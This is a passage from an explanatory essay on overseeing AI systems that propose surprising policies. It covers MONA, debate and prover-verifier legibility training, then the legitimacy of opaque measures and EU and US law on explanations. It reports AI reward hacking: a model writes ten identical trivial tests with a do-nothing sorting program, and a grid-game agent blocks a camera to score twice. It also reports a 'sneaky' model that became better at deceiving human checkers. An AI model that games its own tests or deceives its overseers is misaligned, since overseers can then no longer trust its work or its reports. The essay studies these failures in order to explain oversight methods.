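If the score is faulty, the limit may not make the results any worse. In another of the MONA experiments, a model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning points for each test it passed. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. It did well on its own tests and badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the researchers'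 tests.

If the score is sound, the limit can exclude brilliant moves. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because its foresight surprised people. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts this is the best example. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators began to see its point once it was on the board. According to Filan, some of the programs' opening moves baffled people more, though playing ten moves ahead often explained them. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that amateur, and Lindner liked the idea.

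Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a program would do at least as well as its overseer if training were perfect and the overseer knew exactly how well they would do from any position. Under those conditions, MONA picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and the reward the overseer would go on to earn from there. The overseer's own choice is always among the options, so the best option is worth at least as much. The program improves on the overseer when it tries a good step that the overseer would not have thought of but can recognise as good. Lindner compares this to reading a student's research proposal and seeing that it is excellent, though he would never have come up with it.

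Overseers' ability to recognize good proposals is limited too. If the grandmaster who admired AlphaZero's bishop move but not its pawn push had been its overseer, training might have kept the bishop move but lost the pawn push.

Real overseers also make errors, and in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to measure how these affect results. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which a program should push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can score twice by blocking the camera first. In the original team's data, the ordinarily trained program cheated in 91.5% of games, while the program trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a simple statistical model trained on examples to judge moves. In the best run, the program still never cheated, but it did the task properly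 in only 11.9% of games.

That figure probably exaggerates the loss in performance. Heath trained the programs for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. Heath also notes that a program that fails at everything cannot cheat, so the absence of cheating proves little. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with an unreliable overseer when training counted real rewards a few steps ahead. Counting rewards further ahead made the program more capable, but eventually the cheating returned.

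How far ahead the system looks is therefore a trade-off between performance and safety. Lindner would use the longest step in which the system cannot do catastrophic harm or set up something people can't recover from. By that standard, a city might let a traffic system learn from a week of queues, because engineers can restore last week's signal timings, but a pension system should not learn from what happens to people over thirty years.

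In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues wanted MONA ready for systems whose cheating people can't detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of the day because they thought developers could usually notice and correct the cheating. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, so nobody can yet say how much worse a system that drafts policy would perform under the limit.

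### Two AIs argue before a judge

MONA does not prevent a single bad step that sounds good. The system still gets more reward when the overseer thinks well of a proposal, so training can reward persuasion. Debate is meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whereas a lone AI adviser has no opponent to expose its own.

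*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% among sceptical judges who had started out wrong. This difference matters for counterintuitive measures because most people who judge a good one start out wrong. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time overall, compared with 78.5% for AI judges instructed to imitate people with various beliefs and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

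A more recent experiment is less encouraging about AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A gain that large would appear about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. Judges who were very confident after the debate were also more reliable. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper calls this a transfer of the benefit, but its statistical test doesn't support that claim (p = 1.0).

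A judge's verdict can also serve as a training reward, a use that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies. Debate could therefore supply the approval that MONA needs. The paper cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of oversight. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but all four kinds succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

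Long arguments are also hard to judge. Suppose one AI defends a pension reform with a forecast that has 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The opposing AI may have good reason to think the forecast is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. It can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound forecast, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. Questioning the AI that wrote the forecast may not help, because it may not know where the flaw is either.

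*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate is too demanding for a weak judge, and proposes that the two AIs instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. Two systems that disagree about the pension reform might find that their disagreement depends on how many people retire at 63, which the judge could look up. This should help when the systems can locate the source of their disagreement, but they can't point the judge to a flaw that neither of them can find.

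### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of strengthening the judge, developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. They trained a small model as a checker and a larger one to write solutions, in repeated rounds:

1. The checker learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
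2. A "helpful" version of the larger model earns rewards for correct solutions that the checker accepts.
3. A "sneaky" version earns rewards for wrong solutions that the checker accepts, which gives the checker harder examples to learn from in the next round.

The helpful version became more accurate over the rounds, and the checker became harder to fool. Human checkers with limited time also got better at judging the helpful version's solutions, though they had played no part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky version's solutions, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

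Training a model to be legible makes it less accurate, because it has to give up solutions that the checker can't follow, while a model trained only for correct answers can use any reasoning that works. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many errors the checkers catch. Suppose that an ordinary model gets 90 of 100 budget calculations right and that staff catch four of its ten errors. A legible model gets only 85 right, but staff catch 12 of its 15 errors. If staff accept every correct calculation, they end up with 90 good and six bad ones from the ordinary model, and 85 good and three bad ones from the legible model. The legible model is the better choice if a bad calculation does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a good one does good.

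The checker also needs problems with known answers to learn from, and tax reforms supply few of these.

### Refusing what nobody can explain, or testing it

An overseer could refuse every measure that nobody can explain. This would rule out moving the traffic counters, but it would also rule out closing the street, and the town would never find out what it had lost. The alternative is to accept some unexplained measures based on other evidence, mainly trials.

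A trial can be worthwhile even if the measure is probably bad. Suppose an unexplained street closure has a 30% chance of saving drivers 100 hours a day and a 70% chance of delaying them by 100 hours a day. If the town closed the street for good, drivers would lose an average of 40 hours a day, or 73,000 hours over five years. In a 30-day trial, they would lose an average of 1,200 hours. If the town then kept the closure only if it worked, drivers would save an average of 53,850 hours over the rest of the five years. The town can't test an irreversible measure and then drop it, so at these odds it should refuse such a measure.

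The calculation assumes that the trial shows the true result. A town that relied on the system's own counters would conclude that moving them had been a great success. To avoid this mistake, it would have to time journeys in a way the system can't influence, for example by sending people to drive the routes with a stopwatch. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable where people can measure results only imperfectly and don't trust themselves to judge the steps along the way.

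A town can reasonably accept unexplained proposals for traffic lights, since it can measure queues independently and restore the old timings overnight. A proposal to demolish cheap housing should come with an explanation, because a city can neither test the plan nor reverse it. Requiring one will sometimes block a good plan, but the city has little else to judge it by.

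## Whether a correct but opaque measure can be legitimate

Suppose people timed journeys during the town's trial and found that closing the street shortened them, although no engineer can say why. The council now wants to close the street permanently and fine anyone who drives down it. The trial is evidence that the closure works, but it doesn't settle whether the council has the right to impose it.

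In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that opacity weakens this right even when the results are good. By "algocracy" he means government organised around computer algorithms that collect and sort the data behind decisions, and so shape what people can do. A tax office is partly an algocracy if software chooses whom to audit, even if an official signs every letter. Danaher's worry is separate from privacy, and would remain if everyone had willingly shared their data.

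### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

Danaher adapts an argument about experts by the philosopher David Estlund. It begins with a case for epistocracy, or rule by the people who know most:

1. Some outcomes are better than others however people arrive at them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on reaching the better ones.
2. Every society contains some people who are better than the rest at recognising those outcomes.
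3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if these people have all or most of the power.
4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if power rests with a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund objects to the inference that people who know more should therefore have power. He holds that power over people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can distrust an elite however much it knows. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Estlund calls a state legitimate when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to enforce them, so good commands from the wrong process would not be enough.

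Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher describes a threat to legitimacy in his conclusion because he thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. Someone who cared only about results could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made their evidence more accurate, while a concern only for procedure could justify a respectful process that leads to terrible decisions. On Danaher's mixed view, very good results can make up for some loss of understanding, but that loss still counts against a measure's legitimacy.

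The first premise requires more than a general idea of what a system is for. In Danaher's example, software looks for tax evaders. He thinks citizens need to know more than that it picks the people most likely to be cheating. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail, because a state that coerces people without giving them this ability does not respect them as equals.

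Amazon's warehouses illustrate the second premise. An algorithm assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. This wastes less space, and the workers know its purpose, but none of them could find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making could gradually become just as opaque, starting with systems that people can follow and adding others until nobody can follow how decisions are made.

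He gives three reasons why governments can't easily insist on systems that people understand. Companies and agencies keep the systems secret, machine learning finds rules that nobody wrote, and new programs run on top of older ones written by other teams. The second reason is weaker than it looked in 2016. The readable model of pneumonia deaths was as accurate as the less readable one, and the simple rule for sharing flowers earned players about as much as the first AI manager. A government that assumes it must choose between accuracy and understanding may give up understanding without gaining accuracy. But nobody has a readable substitute for a language model that drafts a whole pension reform.

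### Danaher's doubts about the ways out

People could resist by dismantling such systems or refusing to build them. Danaher thinks this would be hard, because the technology is already part of daily life and people often don't notice it. He also thinks resistance could be wrong. A tax office with too few staff can use algorithms to find evaders and raise money for public services. Algorithms may also treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases, although their developers can pass on the same biases.

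The alternative is to keep the systems and help people take part. Danaher considers four ways to do this:

| Proposal | How it might help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People review the algorithm's decisions | They can overrule mistakes | They may not understand the system, or only specialists may, and everyone else would then depend on the specialists |
| Drugs or implants improve people's thinking | More people could follow complex decisions | Modest improvements would not bring the most complex systems within reach |
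| Citizens record what officials do | They gain evidence to use against officials | A recording does not reveal how an algorithm reached its result |
| People get algorithms of their own as partners | The partner could explain the other algorithms | Others would build it, large organisations would still hold the data, and people might simply defer to it |

Danaher supports the last doubt with evidence from chess teams made up of a person and a computer. The people who understood chess best were not on the best teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. Tapestry's allocators made a similar mistake with handbags. A partnership can therefore improve decisions even though the person understands them less. Danaher also considers merging human minds with the algorithms, but he finds the idea speculative and doubts that the notion of an individual citizen would survive it.

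Personal assistants based on language models are now common. They can explain a tax rule to a resident in a minute, which is more help than most people had in 2016. But if an opaque system produced the rule, the assistant can only offer a plausible explanation, and the resident can't tell whether it is right.

Danaher thinks a combination might work best, in which the law permits only systems that the ablest people can follow and enhancement then brings everyone else up to their level. He is pessimistic about this too, because the enhancement may not arrive in time.

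### Measures that people already obey without understanding

Few people with a mortgage could explain why the central bank raised interest rates, and few patients could explain how a regulator decided that a drug was safe. If a measure could bind only the people who understood it, modern governments would have the right to do very little.

Danaher replies that people do depend on experts in this way, but that we should overcome the dependence if we can. He adds that algorithms may widen the gap between those who understand decisions and those who don't. He concedes a lot here, because he makes opaque AI a worse case of a compromise that most people already accept, and he leaves open how much worse it is.

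Experts are easier to challenge than they seem. A central bank publishes its reasons, and rival economists can attack them. Legislators can question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. Citizens who can't follow the argument can still see that people who understand it are debating it. Critics of an opaque system have no reasoning to attack. They can test its results or consult another AI, but a second AI may share the first one's blind spots, as the strongest Go programs did. A council can switch off a system, as it can dismiss an adviser, but only if it has kept staff who can do the work without it.

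Drug approval shows that people can sometimes do without an explanation of why something works. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it acted on the brain, relying instead on trials that other researchers could repeat. But a driver can't refuse a road closure as a patient can refuse lithium, so good evidence doesn't justify both in the same way.

These examples involve two kinds of reason. Reasons for a measure explain why it should work, such as the queue that builds up between B and C when drivers take the detour. Reasons to trust its source include its record, who checked it, what they have to gain and who can overrule it. Most people have only the second kind of reason to accept an interest rate. Danaher's first premise is too strong if it requires every citizen to have reasons for the measure itself. It is more plausible if it requires that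 someone independent can examine those reasons and that everyone else can see whether someone has done so.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. If so, standards developed for human rulers would apply to algorithms with less force, and critics of rule by algorithm would need a new argument.

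That might be right if an algorithm governed alone, but a council that adopts an algorithm's proposal still has its duties. A councillor who can't say why a family lost its housing benefit has failed that family, whether or not the software could owe it anything.

### Whether being right gives a right to rule

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz justifies authority in a way that does not depend on the public's understanding. He holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. Hikers in fog want to get home alive, and they are more likely to if they obey a guide who knows the mountain. The guide's order also replaces their own judgement, because hikers who reconsider every turn lose the benefit of having a guide.

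Raz defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* gives the example of a commissioner whose office provides such a reason against acting out of favouritism. If an AI system had the kind of authority Raz describes, its measures would likewise exclude some of citizens' own reasons for acting otherwise, including the feeling that a measure looked wrong.

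An opaque system could pass Raz's test, but high average accuracy would not show that it does. Suppose a system advises a resident on 80 routine matters, where nobody is inclined to disobey it, and 20 strange ones. It is right on 90% of the routine matters and 40% of the strange ones, or 80 in total. The resident, deciding alone, would get 60% of each kind right, or 60 in total. Always following the system is therefore better than never following it, but the resident would get 84 right by following it on routine matters and deciding the strange ones alone. On these figures, the system has authority only over the routine matters.

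To apply the test, people therefore need a separate record for counterintuitive measures. KataGo's long-hidden weakness showed that such a record is hard to obtain. Even if Raz is right about what would give a system authority, people can't know whether it has authority over them unless they can check whether it serves them better.

Citizens also differ in the reasons that apply to them. A tax schedule that trades output for equality may serve one citizen's aims well and frustrate another's. By Raz's test, only the first citizen might have to defer to it, which is a problem because both have to pay the tax.

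In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further, arguing that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever that is feasible. His reason is that a superintelligence would be far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, so its beliefs on most topics would be more likely to be true than ours.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* distinguishes theoretical authority, which concerns beliefs, from practical authority, which concerns actions, and notes that the Pope has both over Catholics. A superintelligence might have theoretical authority, deserving complete trust when it predicts that closing a street will shorten journeys. But it would need some further basis for a right to fine drivers. A doctor who is certain that a patient should stop smoking still has no right to confiscate the cigarettes.

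Many policy questions also concern values, where it is harder to show that one adviser knows better. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports an experiment that gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. All four models chose to pull it more often than people did. In the other two, saving five people meant pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise have lived. Claude was very reluctant to do either, while the other three models were quite willing.

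A city that deferred to "AI" on such a question would in effect be choosing one supplier's moral leanings. Engel points out that these come from training methods that companies often don't disclose. A superintelligence might reason its way to better moral views than any of the four, but the public would need some way to verify this before deferring to it.

### What the public must be able to check

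Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how the powerful use it and who they are. If the street closure is a correct measure, the council has a good answer to the first question, but it must also show that it followed proper rules and that voters gave it this power. Lazar denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to rule.

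Lazar argues that power can meet these standards only if it meets a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise it can determine whether the powerful are using it properly. In one of his examples, a town appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. A constable then orders a resident to pick up litter that she didn't drop. The constable's appointment is real, but the resident has no way to verify it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed.

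He compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent may not count if people don't know what they are consenting to. Consent also has to be public, so that a neighbour who sees someone driving off in your car can find out that you lent it. People can withdraw consent, but only if they know it is in force.

The constables' case supports a weaker conclusion than Danaher's. A badge and a public register would give the resident reason to trust the source, and that seems to be enough for the question of who holds power. The resident doesn't need to know why litter is bad for the town or how the computer drew the names.

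The question of how the powerful act is more demanding. Lazar's standards include rules that people know in advance, equal treatment of similar cases and a chance to see and answer the evidence against you. To check whether a system meets these standards, somebody has to learn the grounds for its decisions. An auditor can learn some of these grounds by changing one fact at a time, as the researchers did with nationality in the loan applications, but this only reveals the influence of facts that the auditor thinks to change.

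Lazar thinks a reasonably competent citizen who makes some effort should be able to determine that power is being used properly. This does not require explaining every decision to every person, and explanations of a whole decision system may achieve it better than explanations of single decisions. Abiri likewise thinks the framework of government has to provide reasons that ordinary people can understand, but they need not be able to analyze every output. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adds that people may come to regard an institution as legitimate because they understand its structure, the limits of its power and its accountability.

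Some philosophers think a government can be legitimate even if ordinary citizens are not in a position to know it, just as a will can be valid even if the heirs have lost it. Lazar answers that living as equals partly means being able to tell that others are treating you as an equal. This is persuasive for a state that never lets the public see its records, but less so for a single opaque measure from an otherwise open council, because residents have plenty of other evidence about how the council treats them.

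### A closed street and a refused licence

Abiri reports a test from the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, which says that public authorities should be able to connect a decision to the relevant facts and applicable rules in a way that is accessible to the people it affects. An opaque measure can pass or fail this test depending on what is opaque about it.

A fine for driving down the closed street passes easily, because the rule is on a sign and the driver ignored it. The closure can also pass. The council can say that it closed the street because journeys got shorter during the trial, and publish the journey times. This is a public reason that anyone can dispute, even though it doesn't explain why the journeys got shorter.

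A driver who is refused a licence because of an opaque risk score doesn't know which facts counted against her, so she can't correct a mistake or argue that a fact is irrelevant. The system's overall accuracy doesn't help her, because her score may still be wrong.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) defends an individual's right to an explanation, which people need to argue for their own interests. The duties Lazar describes are owed mainly to the political community, and he regards the two views as complementary. The refused driver needs to know what to challenge, and the public needs to know whether the licensing system treats applicants equally. Publishing the score's accuracy would help the public somewhat but give the driver nothing to use in an appeal.

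Making the score public might not be enough either. Bell thinks people would probably not accept a law based on a counterintuitive correlation, even if it predicted harm well. He describes a 1960 American rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, but everyone could understand the reason for it.

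An opaque score could be much more accurate than the age rule. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pilots over 60, 20 will have a heart attack in the next few years. The age rule grounds all 1,000. The score grounds only 100, including 18 of the 20. It lets the other 900 keep flying, including two who will have a heart attack, and wrongly grounds 82 pilots instead of 980. Most pilots would be better off under the score. But the 82 would lose their careers for reasons nobody could give them, whereas under the age rule they could at least have campaigned for a higher limit.

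Letting any grounded pilot request a medical examination would answer much of this objection. Doctors would then decide on grounds the pilot could see and contest, and the opaque score would be used only to choose whom to examine. An appeal to another opaque system would not have the same effect.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk (2025) warns that two popular remedies for opacity leave citizens dependent on experts. One is to publish information about the system, which most people can't interpret. The other is to tell a person what would have changed the result, for example that a pilot would have passed with lower blood pressure. The pilot may find that useful, but it doesn't tell her whether blood pressure should count so heavily or who decided that it should. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise the power algorithms exercise and make clear who is responsible for it.

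### What people regard as legitimate

Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), ran an online experiment with 572 people on how legitimate they found EU decisions made by politicians, by AI or by both together. Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and its results about the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

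Explanations can raise trust, though not in every situation. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested how people reacted to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible, but the effects differed between the two cases.

People may care about taking part in decisions mainly because they want good results. In a laboratory experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, and participants could pay to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

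Most participants believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they valued influence as a way of sending the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of taking part. If this holds more widely, people might mind losing their say less under an AI system whose results they liked. However, the experiment involved no AI, and choosing a charity is very different from choosing a pension age.

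Such findings matter to a government because people who regard a measure as legitimate are more likely to comply without enforcement. But the findings can't show that the government has a right to people's compliance. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that theorists who write about automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

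If acceptance were enough for legitimacy, an AI system could make its own measures legitimate by arguing for them well, and AI systems argue better than champion debaters, even when their claims are false. A council could also easily exploit the preference for politicians working with AI by having an official sign whatever the system recommended. Residents might approve as much as if the official had checked it.

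Disapproval is no better as a test, since residents may reject a fair measure because it ends a privilege.

### Whether understanding has to come first

Understanding can come before acceptance, after it or not at all. What people can rely on in the meantime depends on who understands the measure:

| Who understands why the measure works | What everyone else can rely on |
|---|---|
| Most residents | Their own judgement |
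| Independent experts | Open argument among the experts |
| Nobody, but a trial has tested it | Published results and the power to end it |
| Nobody, and nobody has tested it | The word of whoever runs the system |

Danaher's argument is strongest against the last case. Residents there can't check any reasons for the measure or for trusting its source, so they are obeying on faith even if the measure is right. Where there are independent experts, residents are in the same position as they already are with the central bank.

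The hard case is a measure that has been tested but not explained. A volunteer in a drug trial can give informed consent even though nobody knows whether the drug works, because she is aware of that uncertainty. Residents can similarly authorise a street closure. Before the vote, they need to understand how long it will last, what will count as success, who will measure it and how to stop it, but not how the traffic works.

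The comparison is imperfect, because the volunteer agrees for herself, while a resident who votes against the closure gets it anyway. People who lose any other democratic vote also have to accept the result. But if they can read the reasons for a measure, they can look for flaws in them and try to win the next vote. A resident who opposes an unexplained closure can argue only from its results, so the council has to keep measuring and publishing them after the trial ends, so that she can use them to argue against the closure if journeys get longer again.

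Some measures can't be undone by a later vote. Once an estate has been demolished, its tenants can't get it back by withdrawing their consent. Before anyone acts on such a measure, somebody outside the government and the company that built the system has to understand the case for it, even if the council already has an explanation. If nobody outside can, the measure may still be correct, but the people it binds have no reason to believe so.

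## What the law requires: reasons, explanations and human oversight

European law lets a driver demand an explanation if his licence application fails because of a risk score. That right doesn't cover a street closure he dislikes, because the closure isn't a decision about him in particular, but he may be able to challenge the reasons the public body gave for it.

### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, can give their point of view and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them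 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settles much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit and so did not explain the refusal.

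An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to, although the firm had sent her nothing new. CK went back to court, where an expert advised that she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

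The European judges, however, held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to enable her to contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

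Suppose a firm starts every applicant at 620 points, subtracts 35 for each change of address in the past five years and adds four for each year of age above 18. It rejects anyone who scores below 600. A 28-year-old with four changes of address scores 520 and is rejected. If the firm tells her that she would have scored 625 with one change, she can reply that three of the four belong to someone with the same name. If the score depended on hundreds of interacting factors, seeing the formula would not have led her to the mistake. Being told what would have changed her score still does not settle whether moving house should count against anyone, which was Pamuk's objection to such explanations.

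The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The Court also held that a firm must explain its system however complex it is, and that claiming a trade secret does not automatically excuse the firm from doing so. The firm must show the supposed secret to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore have to rely on officials to check part of the explanation she receives.

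Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes or ends a contract. The ruling therefore covered cases like Dun & Bradstreet's, where the company could argue that the phone operator made the decision and that it had only supplied a number.

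Article 22 still doesn't cover a decision in which a person plays a real part. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies even if an employee makes the final decision, as long as the organisation bases it on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for jobs, loans or benefits. A person who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

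It is unclear how useful Article 86 is at present. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list it among the exceptions to the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an organisation might argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain.

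None of these rights would have helped the parents in Boston. The timetable affected their children, but it was a decision about schools, and no system had scored anyone.

### Seat belts, smog and the census

For general measures, the older duty to give reasons matters more. American courts have developed it in detail for the rules that government agencies make. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the road safety agency had required carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach. The agency then cancelled the requirement because it thought many people would detach the belts and few lives would be saved.

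The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation. The agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It had also overlooked that an automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, protects a passenger who does nothing. The judges were examining a forecast of how people would respond, which is usually the hardest part to follow in the case for a counterintuitive measure. They required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

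An agency may also have to say under what conditions its rule would stop working. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put on hold an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to limit smog-forming pollution that drifts between states. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower courts had suspended it in about half of them. The majority found that the agency had not adequately explained whether its limits still made sense with fewer states. An agency that knew only that a model had recommended the limits would have struggled to explain this.

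In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent a decision back to the Commerce Department because the stated reason for it seemed "contrived". The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that he could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, but after its ruling the census went ahead without it.

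A council that closed a clinic to save on heating but published a memo citing patient safety would have the same problem. The case is different if officials ask a model for advice, check its argument and adopt the measure because the argument persuades them. The model's explanation may not reflect how it produced the advice, but the officials have given their own true reason, and the law examines the public body's reasons.

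Courts rarely discover contrived reasons, because they normally judge an agency on the documents it submits. In Britain, a duty of candour requires public bodies to be open with a court that reviews their decisions. In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) propose making audits of algorithms part of this duty, so that judges can learn what a system did and what data it used. They also want governments to assess a system's likely effects before buying it or while designing it.

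Legislatures have more freedom than agencies. American judges generally uphold an economic law if they can think of any rational basis for it, even one that no legislator mentioned. A strange tax schedule could therefore survive as a statute but fail as an agency rule. The EU must state the reasons for its own laws, though a general account of the situation and the aims is usually enough.

### When the reason is "the model predicts it works"

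Bell thinks a counterintuitive rule based on an unexplained correlation would probably fail in an American court. In his example, a grid is used to license lorry drivers partly by credit score, and judges would want an intuitive or causal link between credit scores and dangerous driving. He also thinks such a rule would undermine public consultation. Agencies usually have to publish a draft and consider people's comments, but critics of an unexplained correlation would have to find its cause themselves or show that it was a coincidence.

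Bell raises a further problem, based on a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. An agency may be doing that if the legal standard is whether a driver is safe but its model in practice measures whether she has good credit.

In the agency's defense, officials often rely on instruments they can't explain. A police officer can use a speed gun without knowing the physics, as long as somebody has tested the gun. The Supreme Court has also told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own field. Bell himself describes OMEGA, a computer model the EPA used to predict how carmakers would comply with possible emissions limits. But OMEGA is not a machine-learning system, so critics can examine the assumptions people wrote into it.

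A speed gun's readings can be compared with a second instrument. The effects of a new rule can't be measured until the rule is in force somewhere, so testing a model on old data is weaker support, as the asthma error showed. Judging by these precedents, the result would probably depend on what else the agency could show:

| Ground for the rule | Probable result in an American court |
|---|---|
| A model recommends it, and nobody has tested it | The rule fails |
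| The model predicted past outcomes well | Uncertain, because judges may defer to the agency's expertise |
| A trial produced the intended effect | The rule survives if the agency has also considered objections and obvious alternatives |
| Officials invented a reason to hide their reliance on the model | The rule fails if the court finds out |

The third row would cover the street closure that no engineer can explain. The journey times are facts with a rational connection to the decision.

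### Governments that draft with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, citing internal records and staff interviews, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. According to the report, officials wanted a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that rules needed only to be "good enough". A 30-day schedule would leave little time to work out why a provision should succeed, and a court would examine that reasoning.

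In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and use AI to suggest amendments. The government forecast that this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster, but the forecast doesn't cover the quality of the laws. The system is supposed to look for changes that nobody has requested, so it would be closer than a drafting assistant to an AI that proposes surprising policies.

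Albania is often mentioned alongside these two, but its best-known project concerns public contracts. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister that would end corruption in the awarding of contracts. Diella had already been helping people obtain documents on a government website. Its role in judging bids was only an announcement, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for how Diella worked. Albania had separately announced plans to use AI to help bring its laws into line with the EU's.

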